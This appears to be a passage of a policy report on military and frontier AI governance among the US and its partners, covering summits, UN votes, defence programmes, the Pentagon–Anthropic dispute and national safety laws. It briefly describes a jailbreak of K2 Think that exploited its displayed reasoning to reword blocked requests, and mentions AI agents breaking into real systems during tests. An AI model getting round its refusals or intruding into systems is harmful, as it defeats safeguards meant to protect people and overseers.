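The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits brought together governments, companies and researchers and produced non-binding texts. About 60 countries, including the United States, signed the first text, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). China also signed it. That text, REAIM (2023), is mostly an agreement to keep talking. It commits governments to human responsibility for decisions and to "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", and invites them to write national strategies.

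The second text, from Seoul, is more specific. The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reproduces it and reports that 61 countries supported it, including the United States, the UK and Japan. They agreed to maintain appropriate human involvement, including measures on human control over the use of force, and to work on strict testing. They also declared it crucial to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States, the UK and France had used this nuclear wording in a joint paper in 2022. The United States also put it in the first draft of its own declaration in February 2023 but dropped it from the final version.

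The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its text, REAIM (2026), turns the earlier principles into tasks that an outsider could check:

- test each system against requirements that match its risks, and link it to the specific uses for which it has passed
- carry out legal reviews of weapons that use AI
- keep audit trails, with a way to report incidents and learn from them
- make sure that systems which advise on decisions support human judgement and do not replace it
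- consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, to avoid escalation by accident

The military text also mentions loss of control as a risk and warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it. It includes incident reporting, which is missing from the civilian declarations that the United States has signed with its partners.

Of the 85 countries attending, 35 initially signed the A Coruña Declaration on military AI, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. It includes the UK and Japan, but not the United States, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

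### What the UN resolutions ask for

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The resolutions mainly aim to move governments towards a treaty and do not themselves ban anything. The 2025 resolution called for the existing talks in Geneva to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

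A second resolution, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, covers military AI in general, including software for intelligence, logistics and planning. In 2025 it asked for little more than three days of informal talks, but the United States and Russia voted against it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The talks, held in Geneva in June 2026, were the first on the subject under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

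A third resolution calls for human control over nuclear weapons systems that use AI. A UN committee approved it in November 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and the UK voted against it, as did France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. The American and British votes are awkward given the principle both governments had endorsed in Seoul, though a government can accept that principle and still object to a resolution on how it should run its nuclear forces.

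The table shows how the seven governments acted. "Unconfirmed" means that public summaries of the list or vote leave the country's choice unclear.

| Country | Political Declaration | REAIM 2023 and 2024 | REAIM 2026 | Autonomous weapons: 2023, 2024, 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | Wrote it | Endorsed both | No | For, for, against | Against | Against |
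| UK | Endorsed | Endorsed both | Endorsed | For, for, for | For | Against |
| Japan | Endorsed | Endorsed both | Endorsed | For, for, for | For | Did not oppose |
| India | No | Unconfirmed | No | Against, abstained, for | For, with reservations | Did not oppose |
| UAE | No | Unconfirmed | No | Abstained, did not oppose or abstain, unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Did not oppose |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Unconfirmed | No | Abstained, abstained, unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Did not oppose |
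| Qatar | No | Unconfirmed | No | Did not oppose or abstain in 2023 or 2024; 2025 unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Did not oppose |

The 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total does not show whether any of the seven states changed sides.

### Did the partners follow Washington?

Among these partners, having a defence treaty with the US predicts endorsement fairly well. The UK and Japan are the only two with such a treaty and the only two that endorsed the Political Declaration and the 2026 REAIM text. The Gulf states host American bases and buy American weapons, but this made no visible difference to endorsement.

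The full lists of endorsing states only partly match US alliances. Of the 45 states that endorsed the A Coruña text, 24 are NATO members, and Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea also have defence treaties with the United States. But neutral Austria, Ireland and Switzerland endorsed it too, as did Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China. The early endorsers of the Political Declaration included Libya and the Dominican Republic, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). A government that already follows such rules, or has few AI weapons to restrict, can sign without changing much, whatever its relations with Washington.

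A better test came when the United States changed its position. In 2024 it supported the Seoul text and voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI. In 2025 it voted against both resolutions, and in 2026 it did not endorse the A Coruña text. The UK and Japan did not follow it in any of these three decisions. They had apparently come to support the norm for their own reasons, or at least saw no need to abandon it when its most powerful supporter did.

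India moved in the opposite direction from the United States and does not appear to be deferring to Washington. In 2023 it was one of a handful of countries that voted against the first autonomous weapons resolution. It abstained in 2024, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) records, and voted in favour in 2025. *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, credits the sponsors with trying to accommodate Indian concerns. India still wants the subject to stay in the Geneva talks, where every decision needs consensus. It voted for the military AI resolution but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanations of Vote*, 2025).

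Fear of Russia probably explains some votes better than American influence does. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland rely heavily on American protection, yet they abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons in which the United States voted in favour. All four are also missing from the A Coruña list. Governments that expect to need autonomous drones against a larger army have an obvious reason to be cautious about restricting them.

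Some countries may still have followed the American lead. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, notes that the A Coruña text was the first from a REAIM summit that neither the United States nor China signed, and doubts that there will be another summit. The British and Japanese signatures help maintain the norm in those two countries, but they cannot make up for the absence of the states that build the most military AI. Those states fit Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of critical states, whose support a norm needs to achieve its goal.

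The Geneva talks show how much one such state can block. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In September 2026, government experts reached consensus on a text about autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. None of the six partners joined the proposal. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the November conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement that year.

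### What the defence programmes share

The partnerships that put AI into military equipment differ more than the voting records do. The closest is AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, the UK and the United States announced in 2021. It is best known for its plan for nuclear-powered submarines, but a second part, Pillar II, covers AI, autonomy and other advanced technologies.

In April 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia flew drones and drove ground vehicles together at Upavon in southern England. AI models on board found and tracked military targets, including tanks. The teams exchanged models between countries and retrained them during flight to recognise targets they had missed. Later that year the three defence ministers announced plans to run common algorithms on the P-8A, a patrol aircraft all three countries fly, to process data from each other's underwater sensors. Since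 September 2024 an exemption in the American arms trade rules has let approved British and Australian organisations receive many military technologies without a licence for each transfer.

The AUKUS governments have spoken of safe and responsible AI in general terms but have published no common standard for how well a shared model must perform, how much human control it needs or who must approve it after retraining. Legal review mostly depends on each country's own obligations. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. The UK, Japan, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are parties, but the United States and India are not. The Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

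Japan's main AI project with the United States is smaller. In December 2023 the two defence ministries agreed on joint research into AI for drones that would fly alongside Japan's next fighter, which Japan is building with the UK and Italy. The research is meant to let the drones help a human pilot. The announcement described the technical goal but not testing or human control, which other documents cover (in Japan's case, the guideline described below).

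US military AI cooperation with India emphasises industry. In a joint statement in February 2025, the two governments launched the TRUST initiative and announced an alliance for making autonomous systems. They named a partnership between the American company Anduril and India's Mahindra on maritime systems and AI for defence against drones. In October 2025 they signed a ten-year defence framework. The February statement includes plans for joint development and production, but no commitment on testing, human control or legal review of the resulting systems.

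The Gulf programmes combine purchases with some joint work. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the US, a status later used to argue for easier chip exports. In May 2025 it agreed to link its defence procurement agency with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. That November the Emirati state arms company EDGE and Anduril announced a joint venture to build an autonomous aircraft called Omen, and the UAE said it would buy 50. Saudi and American forces have jointly tested drone defences in exercises called Red Sands since 2023. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region and is buying armed American drones and anti-drone systems.

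American arms sales to all these countries come with conditions. Buyers must use the weapons for purposes such as self-defence, protect them from theft, and ask permission before passing them on. US officials can inspect them. Like the licences for chips, these terms mainly concern where equipment goes and who holds it. None of the Gulf programmes has a public rule requiring the buyer to retest a targeting model after changing its software, which would be a different kind of condition.

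### National rules in the UK, Japan and India

The Political Declaration leaves each state to write its own rules, and the partners have done so to very different degrees.

The UK published a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022, before the American declaration. It has five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Under the policy, it is unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In November 2024, a directive called *JSP 936* turned the principles into duties for the Ministry of Defence. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks early and refer serious ones upwards.

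These principles overlap with the Pentagon's five from 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. However, the ministry developed its own with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, and NATO had adopted a similar set in 2021. The UK also belongs to the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum the Pentagon set up in 2020 where officials compare their approaches to ethics. American ideas very likely reached London through these channels, but the allies discussing them already agreed on most points.

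Japan is a more likely case of norms spreading through a partnership. In June 2025 its defence ministry issued a guideline on responsible AI in the research and development of equipment. Officials first classify each project as high or low risk, depending on how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then need a legal and policy review, followed by a technical review of reliability, bias, safety and whether operators can understand the system. The ministry will not develop lethal weapons that work with no human involvement.

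The guideline came 19 months after Japan endorsed the Political Declaration, which recommends the same kinds of legal review and testing. This resemblance is the main evidence of American influence, but Japan might have written something similar anyway, because it had opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons for years and had civilian AI guidelines to draw on. The guideline cannot be a result of the Technology Prosperity Deal, which came four months later.

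India never endorsed the American declaration, but its defence research organisation launched its own framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI in October 2024. The framework gives developers and the armed forces criteria under five headings: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The three Gulf partners are not known to have published comparable rules.

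### Do shared operations lead to shared standards?

One argument holds that military partnerships spread safety practices because forces will have to adopt common test data and common definitions of failure to share models safely. If a British team retrains a model in flight and an Australian drone then uses it, the Australian commander needs to know what the new version can recognise, how often it is wrong and whether anyone has tested it in fog, because a mistake could kill allied troops. NATO countries have long agreed on common ammunition and radio procedures for similar reasons.

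An American company that wants to sell a weapon to the UK also has to provide evidence of how the weapon behaves, because British lawyers cannot complete an Article 36 legal review without it. This is harder when a model is retrained often. A review covers a system as it was on a certain date, and a model that changes every few hours could soon be different enough to need another. AUKUS partners will need a rule for when a changed model counts as new, and agreeing on one would save them a lot of work.

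Allies can share equipment and procedures for decades without adopting the same limits on weapons. The UK and Japan have renounced cluster munitions by treaty. The United States has not, but all three still operate together, and an article of the treaty allows this. Armed forces handle these differences with national exceptions. A British unit follows British rules, and the coalition plans around them. Allies could easily handle AI the same way, using a common model on their aircraft while each country sets its own rules about what the model may attack.

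The programmes have also moved faster than the rules. The AUKUS partners exchanged AI models in flight at the Upavon trial in 2023 and loosened their trade restrictions in 2024, but three years after the trial they still had no public common standard for testing the models. The Emirati venture had its first order as soon as it was announced. Developers may well test these systems thoroughly under contracts that outsiders cannot read. Even so, any shared rules seem likely to cover technical matters such as data formats and measures of accuracy, because operations depend on them, while each government still decides for itself which targets a machine may choose.

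### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US conduct has mattered more to norms for responsible military use of AI since the United States stopped supporting international texts on the subject. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, to stop suppliers from restricting what the armed forces could do with a model.

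Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon. It wanted to keep two restrictions and asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that AI could assemble scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. It did not object to most other military work.

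The Pentagon's spokesman answered that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. This is a serious argument, because elected governments are accountable for the use of force in a way that companies are not, and a commander would not want a supplier's policy to stop a system from working during an operation. The Pentagon also has its own directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before they enter service.

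When the talks failed, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive said the agreement reflected similar limits on surveillance and weapons. If so, the government may have objected mainly to the supplier having final authority, rather than to the limits themselves.

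Courts have disagreed about the designation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month.

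The ruling could leave allies with fewer safeguards on the US systems they buy. A developer's restrictions on its model apply to foreign users without any decision by their governments. If the Pentagon treats the developer's ability to impose those restrictions as a danger in military systems, versions built for it will probably have fewer of them, and partners that buy the same systems will have to rely on their own rules. The UK and Japan have such rules, but a Gulf state with no published doctrine might have had no written limits except the developer's.

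### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that helps analysts find and prioritise targets, contributed to strikes on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

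The cause is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

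Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving a target has little time to check a building's current use. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though the work is less rushed than that suggests because many people work on targets at once and prepare some long in advance. An out-of-date map would mislead an analyst with or without AI, but an old error is more likely to cause harm when a system produces more targets.

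Rules on autonomous weapons would not have applied to Maven if, as Amodei said, people made the final decisions. The Political Declaration, which the United States wrote, does apply to systems in which people make the final decisions, through its measures on training, testing and over-reliance on machines. The A Coruña text goes further by including a paragraph on systems that advise human decision-makers and a call for incident reporting. The United States declined to endorse that text three weeks before the war began.

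## Safety rules adopted in the partner countries

None of the six partners is known to have a law that requires developers to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Developers there work under general laws, such as those on privacy and online content, and under guidelines that they can mostly ignore without penalty. Most of these measures are older than the American agreements.

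| Partner | Main measures for AI developers | Testing frontier models before release | Reporting AI incidents | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | General laws; no frontier AI act | Voluntary, through UK AISI | No general duty; new powers proposed in a cyber security bill | Government promised a bill in 2024, before the September 2025 deal |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, without penalties; guidelines for business | Guidance only | Guidance only | Act passed five months before the October 2025 deal |
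| India | AI Governance Guidelines; binding rules on labelling AI-generated media | Voluntary | Voluntary, except for cyberattacks | Draft guidelines came a month before TRUST, final ones nine months after |
| UAE | National charter; data rules in Dubai's financial centre | No known duty | No known duty | Charter issued in 2024, before the May 2025 partnership |
| Saudi Arabia | Ethics principles; guidelines on generative AI | No known duty | No known duty | Issued in 2023 and 2024, before the November 2025 partnership |
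| Qatar | Security guidelines; central bank rules for financial firms | No known duty | No known duty | Issued in 2024, before Pax Silica |

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The act created a headquarters of ministers, led by the prime minister, to draw up a national AI plan. Companies have to make an effort to cooperate with government policy. If an AI system violates people's rights, officials can investigate and offer guidance but cannot impose a fine. In January 2026, for example, the government pressed X to improve its safeguards after the company's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people, but the act gave officials no way to compel the company to do so.

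Japan's April 2024 guidelines for AI businesses come closer to a frontier safety norm. They refer developers of advanced systems to the code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 under Japanese chairmanship. The code recommends testing systems before release and sharing information about incidents. Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and other Japanese companies have since published answers to an OECD questionnaire on how they follow it. The Biden administration supported the code, so the United States had some influence, but through the G7 and two years before the Technology Prosperity Deal.

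Japan had considered stricter rules. In February 2024 a group of politicians from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law under which the government would have designated the developers of the largest models, required them to test for safety and report to officials, and punished those who did not. A government panel then studied the question and, in a draft report published on 26 December 2024, favoured existing laws and voluntary action. The panel had started work in August, before Donald Trump won the American election, and published its draft before he took office.

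Domestic worries about low AI use explain fairly well why Japan's act has no penalties. A government white paper in 2024 found that only about 9 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, against 46 per cent in the United States and 56 per cent in China, and ministers wanted Japan to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use it. The American deal endorsed a policy that Japan already had, and no Japanese minister is known to have linked the lack of penalties to an American request.

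### India's guidelines and its binding rules

India's technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Their seven principles include "innovation over restraint". The committee that drafted them, chaired by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, concluded that existing laws could handle most risks for now. It recommended a national database of AI incidents, to which companies would report without fear of punishment, and wanted India's safety institute to help with testing.

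The ministry's consultation draft, published in January 2025, a month before the TRUST initiative, already relied on voluntary commitments and proposed the database. American influence on the final guidelines is still possible, since they came out between TRUST and India's signing of the Pax Silica Declaration.

The events of March 2024 are better evidence of what influenced the ministry. That month it told large platforms to get government permission before offering the public AI models that were "under-tested" or unreliable. Start-up founders and some American investors objected loudly, and within two weeks the ministry dropped the requirement. This was probably the closest any of the six countries has come to a licensing rule for models, and industry defeated it almost a year before the first of the American agreements.

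India does regulate when it sees an immediate harm. Since 2022, companies have had to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, to the government within six hours, though this duty does not cover harm that an AI system causes by itself. New rules on deepfakes require platforms to label AI-generated media and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an order. They took effect on 20 February 2026, the day India signed the Pax Silica Declaration and Jacob Helberg praised India's pro-innovation approach.

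Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that technologically capable states between the United States and China, among them India, South Korea and Singapore, practise "selective alignment", delaying firm commitments while they cannot tell which side's technology and rules will prevail. A government that follows this strategy will tend to choose voluntary guidelines because it can change them easily. India's light rules may therefore resemble US rules without being a result of US influence.

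### Guidance in the Gulf

In 2024, the UAE issued a national AI charter with twelve principles, including safety. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority published ethics principles in 2023 and guidelines on generative AI in January 2024. Neither country attached penalties to these texts or set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Some narrower rules have more force. Dubai's international financial centre, which has its own laws, has regulated autonomous systems that process personal data since 2023. Qatar's central bank requires financial firms to get its approval before they launch a high-risk AI system. This requirement covers a bank's use of a model for decisions such as lending, but it places no duty on the developer of the underlying model.

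The partner countries have responded to much more capable models with studies more than with laws. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) discusses how quickly banks could recover from an AI-assisted attack and how they should limit what agents are authorised to do. The regulator states that its suggestions do not create or signal any supervisory requirement.

A draft Saudi law of April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under their own countries' laws. If an American company did so, American rules would apply on Saudi soil, somewhat as Chavez hopes. But the draft deals with data and jurisdiction, and the United States has no frontier testing law that could apply there.

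### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would test whether a model was approaching it. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments are voluntary, and no government can enforce them.

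G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models, were the two Emirati signatories. Google signed for its UK-based laboratory, Google DeepMind. No Indian, Japanese, Saudi or Qatari company signed, and neither did Stability AI, the British maker of image models. At the 2026 New Delhi summit, Sarvam AI and other Indian developers joined a different set of voluntary commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

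G42 published its framework on time. It sets thresholds for two abilities, helping to create biological threats and carrying out cyberattacks, and ties stronger safeguards to each. The Technology Innovation Institute is not known to have published one. It was not among the 12 companies whose policies METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, compared in December 2025. The institute's models are far smaller than the most advanced ones, so it could argue that the promise to hold back a dangerous model has never applied to it, but it had also promised to publish a framework by a fixed date.

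G42's safety practices are harder to judge than its safety documents. In September 2025 the company and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a fairly small reasoning model. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen, although G42 had cut its ties with Chinese firms two years earlier. This broke no export condition, because anyone can download Qwen. The developers published safety scores that averaged 0.75 out of 1, with 0.72 for resisting jailbreaks and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. Within about a day, the security company Adversa AI reported a jailbreak. K2 Think displayed its reasoning, so an attacker could see which rule had blocked a request and reword the next attempt to avoid it.

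Publishing a weak score of 0.56 was creditable, and few small developers do it. But the scores mostly measure how often the model refuses or resists an attack, while G42's thresholds concern what a model could do for an attacker once it stops refusing. G42 is not known to have published a test of K2 Think against those thresholds. It may have decided that the model was too small to come near them.

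Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without the usual safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency, which no British authority could enforce. Google said it was meeting its commitments but confirmed that it had given UK AISI the model only after the public release.

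The Seoul commitments owe little to the bilateral partnerships. Britain and South Korea hosted the summit a year before the US–UAE agreement. The exception might be G42, which had signed an agreement with Microsoft one month earlier that included a clause on responsible AI. The two companies later set up a foundation in Abu Dhabi to promote responsible AI. Microsoft may well have encouraged G42 to sign the Seoul commitments, but G42 credits the summit, and neither company has described any such encouragement.

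### Two Pax Silica members with binding laws

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 and brought it into force on 22 January 2026, six weeks after signing the Pax Silica Declaration. Anyone who trains a system using at least 10^26 calculations must assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, have a way to respond to incidents, and report the results to the government. Officials acknowledged that no Korean model was large enough for these duties to apply. A threshold based only on the amount of computation also misses models that become dangerous through better training methods. Other provisions cover high-impact uses, such as medical devices, and the labelling of AI-generated content. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

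The government then softened the law by promising not to impose fines for at least a year. Korean start-ups had asked for more time. In a survey of about 100 of them shortly before the law took effect, only 2 per cent had a compliance plan. During the same months, the US was pressing South Korea over technology rules, and in November 2025 it obtained a written promise that Korean digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. The promise mentions fees for using telecoms networks and rules for online platforms, but not the AI Basic Act.

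The EU's AI Act is much stronger. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the draft code of practice that explains these duties. The Commission published the code that July, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

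The EU has delayed a different set of rules, which cover high-risk uses of AI in fields such as hiring and medical equipment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Lawmakers settled on new dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Dozens of European chief executives had also asked for a two-year pause. American officials wanted looser rules too and may have contributed to the delay, but it left in place the duties that fall most directly on American frontier developers, which Washington would presumably have wanted to change first.

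The European Commission presented its Pax Silica signature in June 2026 as part of the EU's own effort towards "tech sovereignty", soon after adopting a package of measures that included a new law on chips. Membership is therefore compatible with binding rules. But a medium-sized country would take a greater risk than the EU or South Korea did if it proposed a demanding new law today while relying on American companies for early access to their models. The EU has a market of 450 million people, which few developers would give up, and South Korea's frontier rules affected nobody at first.

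### The British bill that never came

The UK has the longest public record of ministers explaining their position on AI legislation. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Jones (2026) notes in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that the wording was more tentative by that July, when the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year.

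The bill's main purpose was to turn an existing promise into law. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that several leading developers agreed in 2023 to let governments test their models before release, and that the bill would have required them to do so. If it had passed, Google could not have waited until after the launch to give UK AISI its model, and the institute would have had a legal claim to the American models it lost in September 2026.

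The bill began to fall behind schedule early in 2025. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He was referring mainly to the EU, but the Law Gazette expected British ministers to take note as they worked on their own approach. The same month, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, raised the same suspicion with the science minister. Jackson quotes the department's reply that it was still refining proposals to "incentivise innovation and investment".

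By June 2025 Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year. The Technology Prosperity Deal followed in September. In *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*, lawyers at Pinsent Masons said the deal's pro-innovation language could shape how British law developed. They also saw a gap between the deal and Britain's own action plan, which ties innovation to safety and assurance.

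Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that British regulators mostly check compliance after release, while UK AISI works with developers beforehand, according to the transcript of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). When a member asked which regulators could block a dangerous system in advance, the only example he offered was a set of conditions on automated decisions in data protection law. Britain has legislated on narrower harms, and Narayan mentioned criminal liability for developers whose models can produce child sexual abuse material and new powers to bring more chatbots under online safety law.

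The UK government's legislative programme of May 2026 again had no AI bill. DLA Piper (2026) reported that a bill on regulating for growth would instead let companies test products, including AI, in "sandboxes" (controlled trials under relaxed rules).

Pressure to go further grew in the autumn, after AI agents broke into real systems during tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including no statutory right of access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing if UK AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

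The UK government has taken partial steps through a cyber security bill. On 12 October it said it would consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed regulations and an industry consultation would follow.

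The amendment is part of a cyber bill but could give ministers wider powers over AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that if an essential service such as an energy company relies on a model, ministers could inspect its developer anywhere in the world, make it test the model and penalise it for refusing. Smith is a critic and may be giving the widest possible reading. If she is right, the UK has proposed, a year after signing the Technology Prosperity Deal, a power to order safety tests of American models. Officials would still have to write the regulations, and the power would not itself require every frontier model to pass a test.

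The British government still has no immediate plans for a general law on frontier AI. On 30 November Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, told senior MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for a bill. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models".

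### Why Britain has not legislated

Of all the ministers in the six countries, Reynolds has most clearly linked the absence of a safety law to relations with the United States. But the delay he was explaining was already nearly two years old, and several other things could have caused it.

Lobbying by British frontier developers is an unlikely explanation for the delay, because there are hardly any. Google DeepMind would be the main British-based company under a testing law, and it already shares models with UK AISI. The wider economy mattered more. Starmer's government was counting on AI for growth, and Jackson cites a Microsoft estimate that a five-year delay in adopting it could cost Britain more than £150 billion, though Microsoft sells AI, so the figure deserves some caution. The dispute between AI companies and musicians, writers and film-makers over training data also held up any bill,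 since each side wanted its own terms in it. The dispute explains the June 2025 postponement better than American pressure does, but not why the government didn't pass a short testing bill and leave copyright for later.

Copyright came up again at the Labour Party conference in late September 2026, where Narayan said that British copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model in the UK, so he saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought he was overstating the law, under which copyright owners can sue a developer but the state does not forbid the training. The models that worry MPs come from California and China, and British copyright law does little to make them safe.

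Imitation of other governments explains little of the UK's approach. Ministers had the EU's AI Act as a model and chose not to copy it. They did move in the same direction as Washington in February 2025, when they renamed the safety institute and refused to sign the Paris declaration, and many observers saw the delayed bill as part of the same pattern. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, an academic commentary from Queen Mary University of London, cites press accounts that link these moves to hopes of avoiding American tariffs. If so, ministers were trying to please the Americans, which does not mean they admired American policy.

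The international summits have both helped and delayed the British bill. Its content came from the promises that developers made in 2023 and 2024, and without them there might have been nothing to put into law. Burnham now says he is waiting for the next round of diplomacy. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on human oversight, incident reporting and independent evaluation at their summit in November 2027. A bill that depended on the outcome would be unlikely to become law before 2028.

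American pressure is the explanation with the most direct evidence. For early 2025, that evidence comes from anonymous Labour sources and a committee chair who suspected pressure but was not present at the discussions. It is weak, but it fits the timing, because the bill was delayed just as the new US administration attacked foreign regulation. For late 2026, the evidence is an on-the-record statement by a cabinet minister and a Guardian report, relayed by Constantin, that officials feared UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Their fear had a basis, since they had already seen the United States cut off Fable 5 and ask developers to withhold models from the institute.

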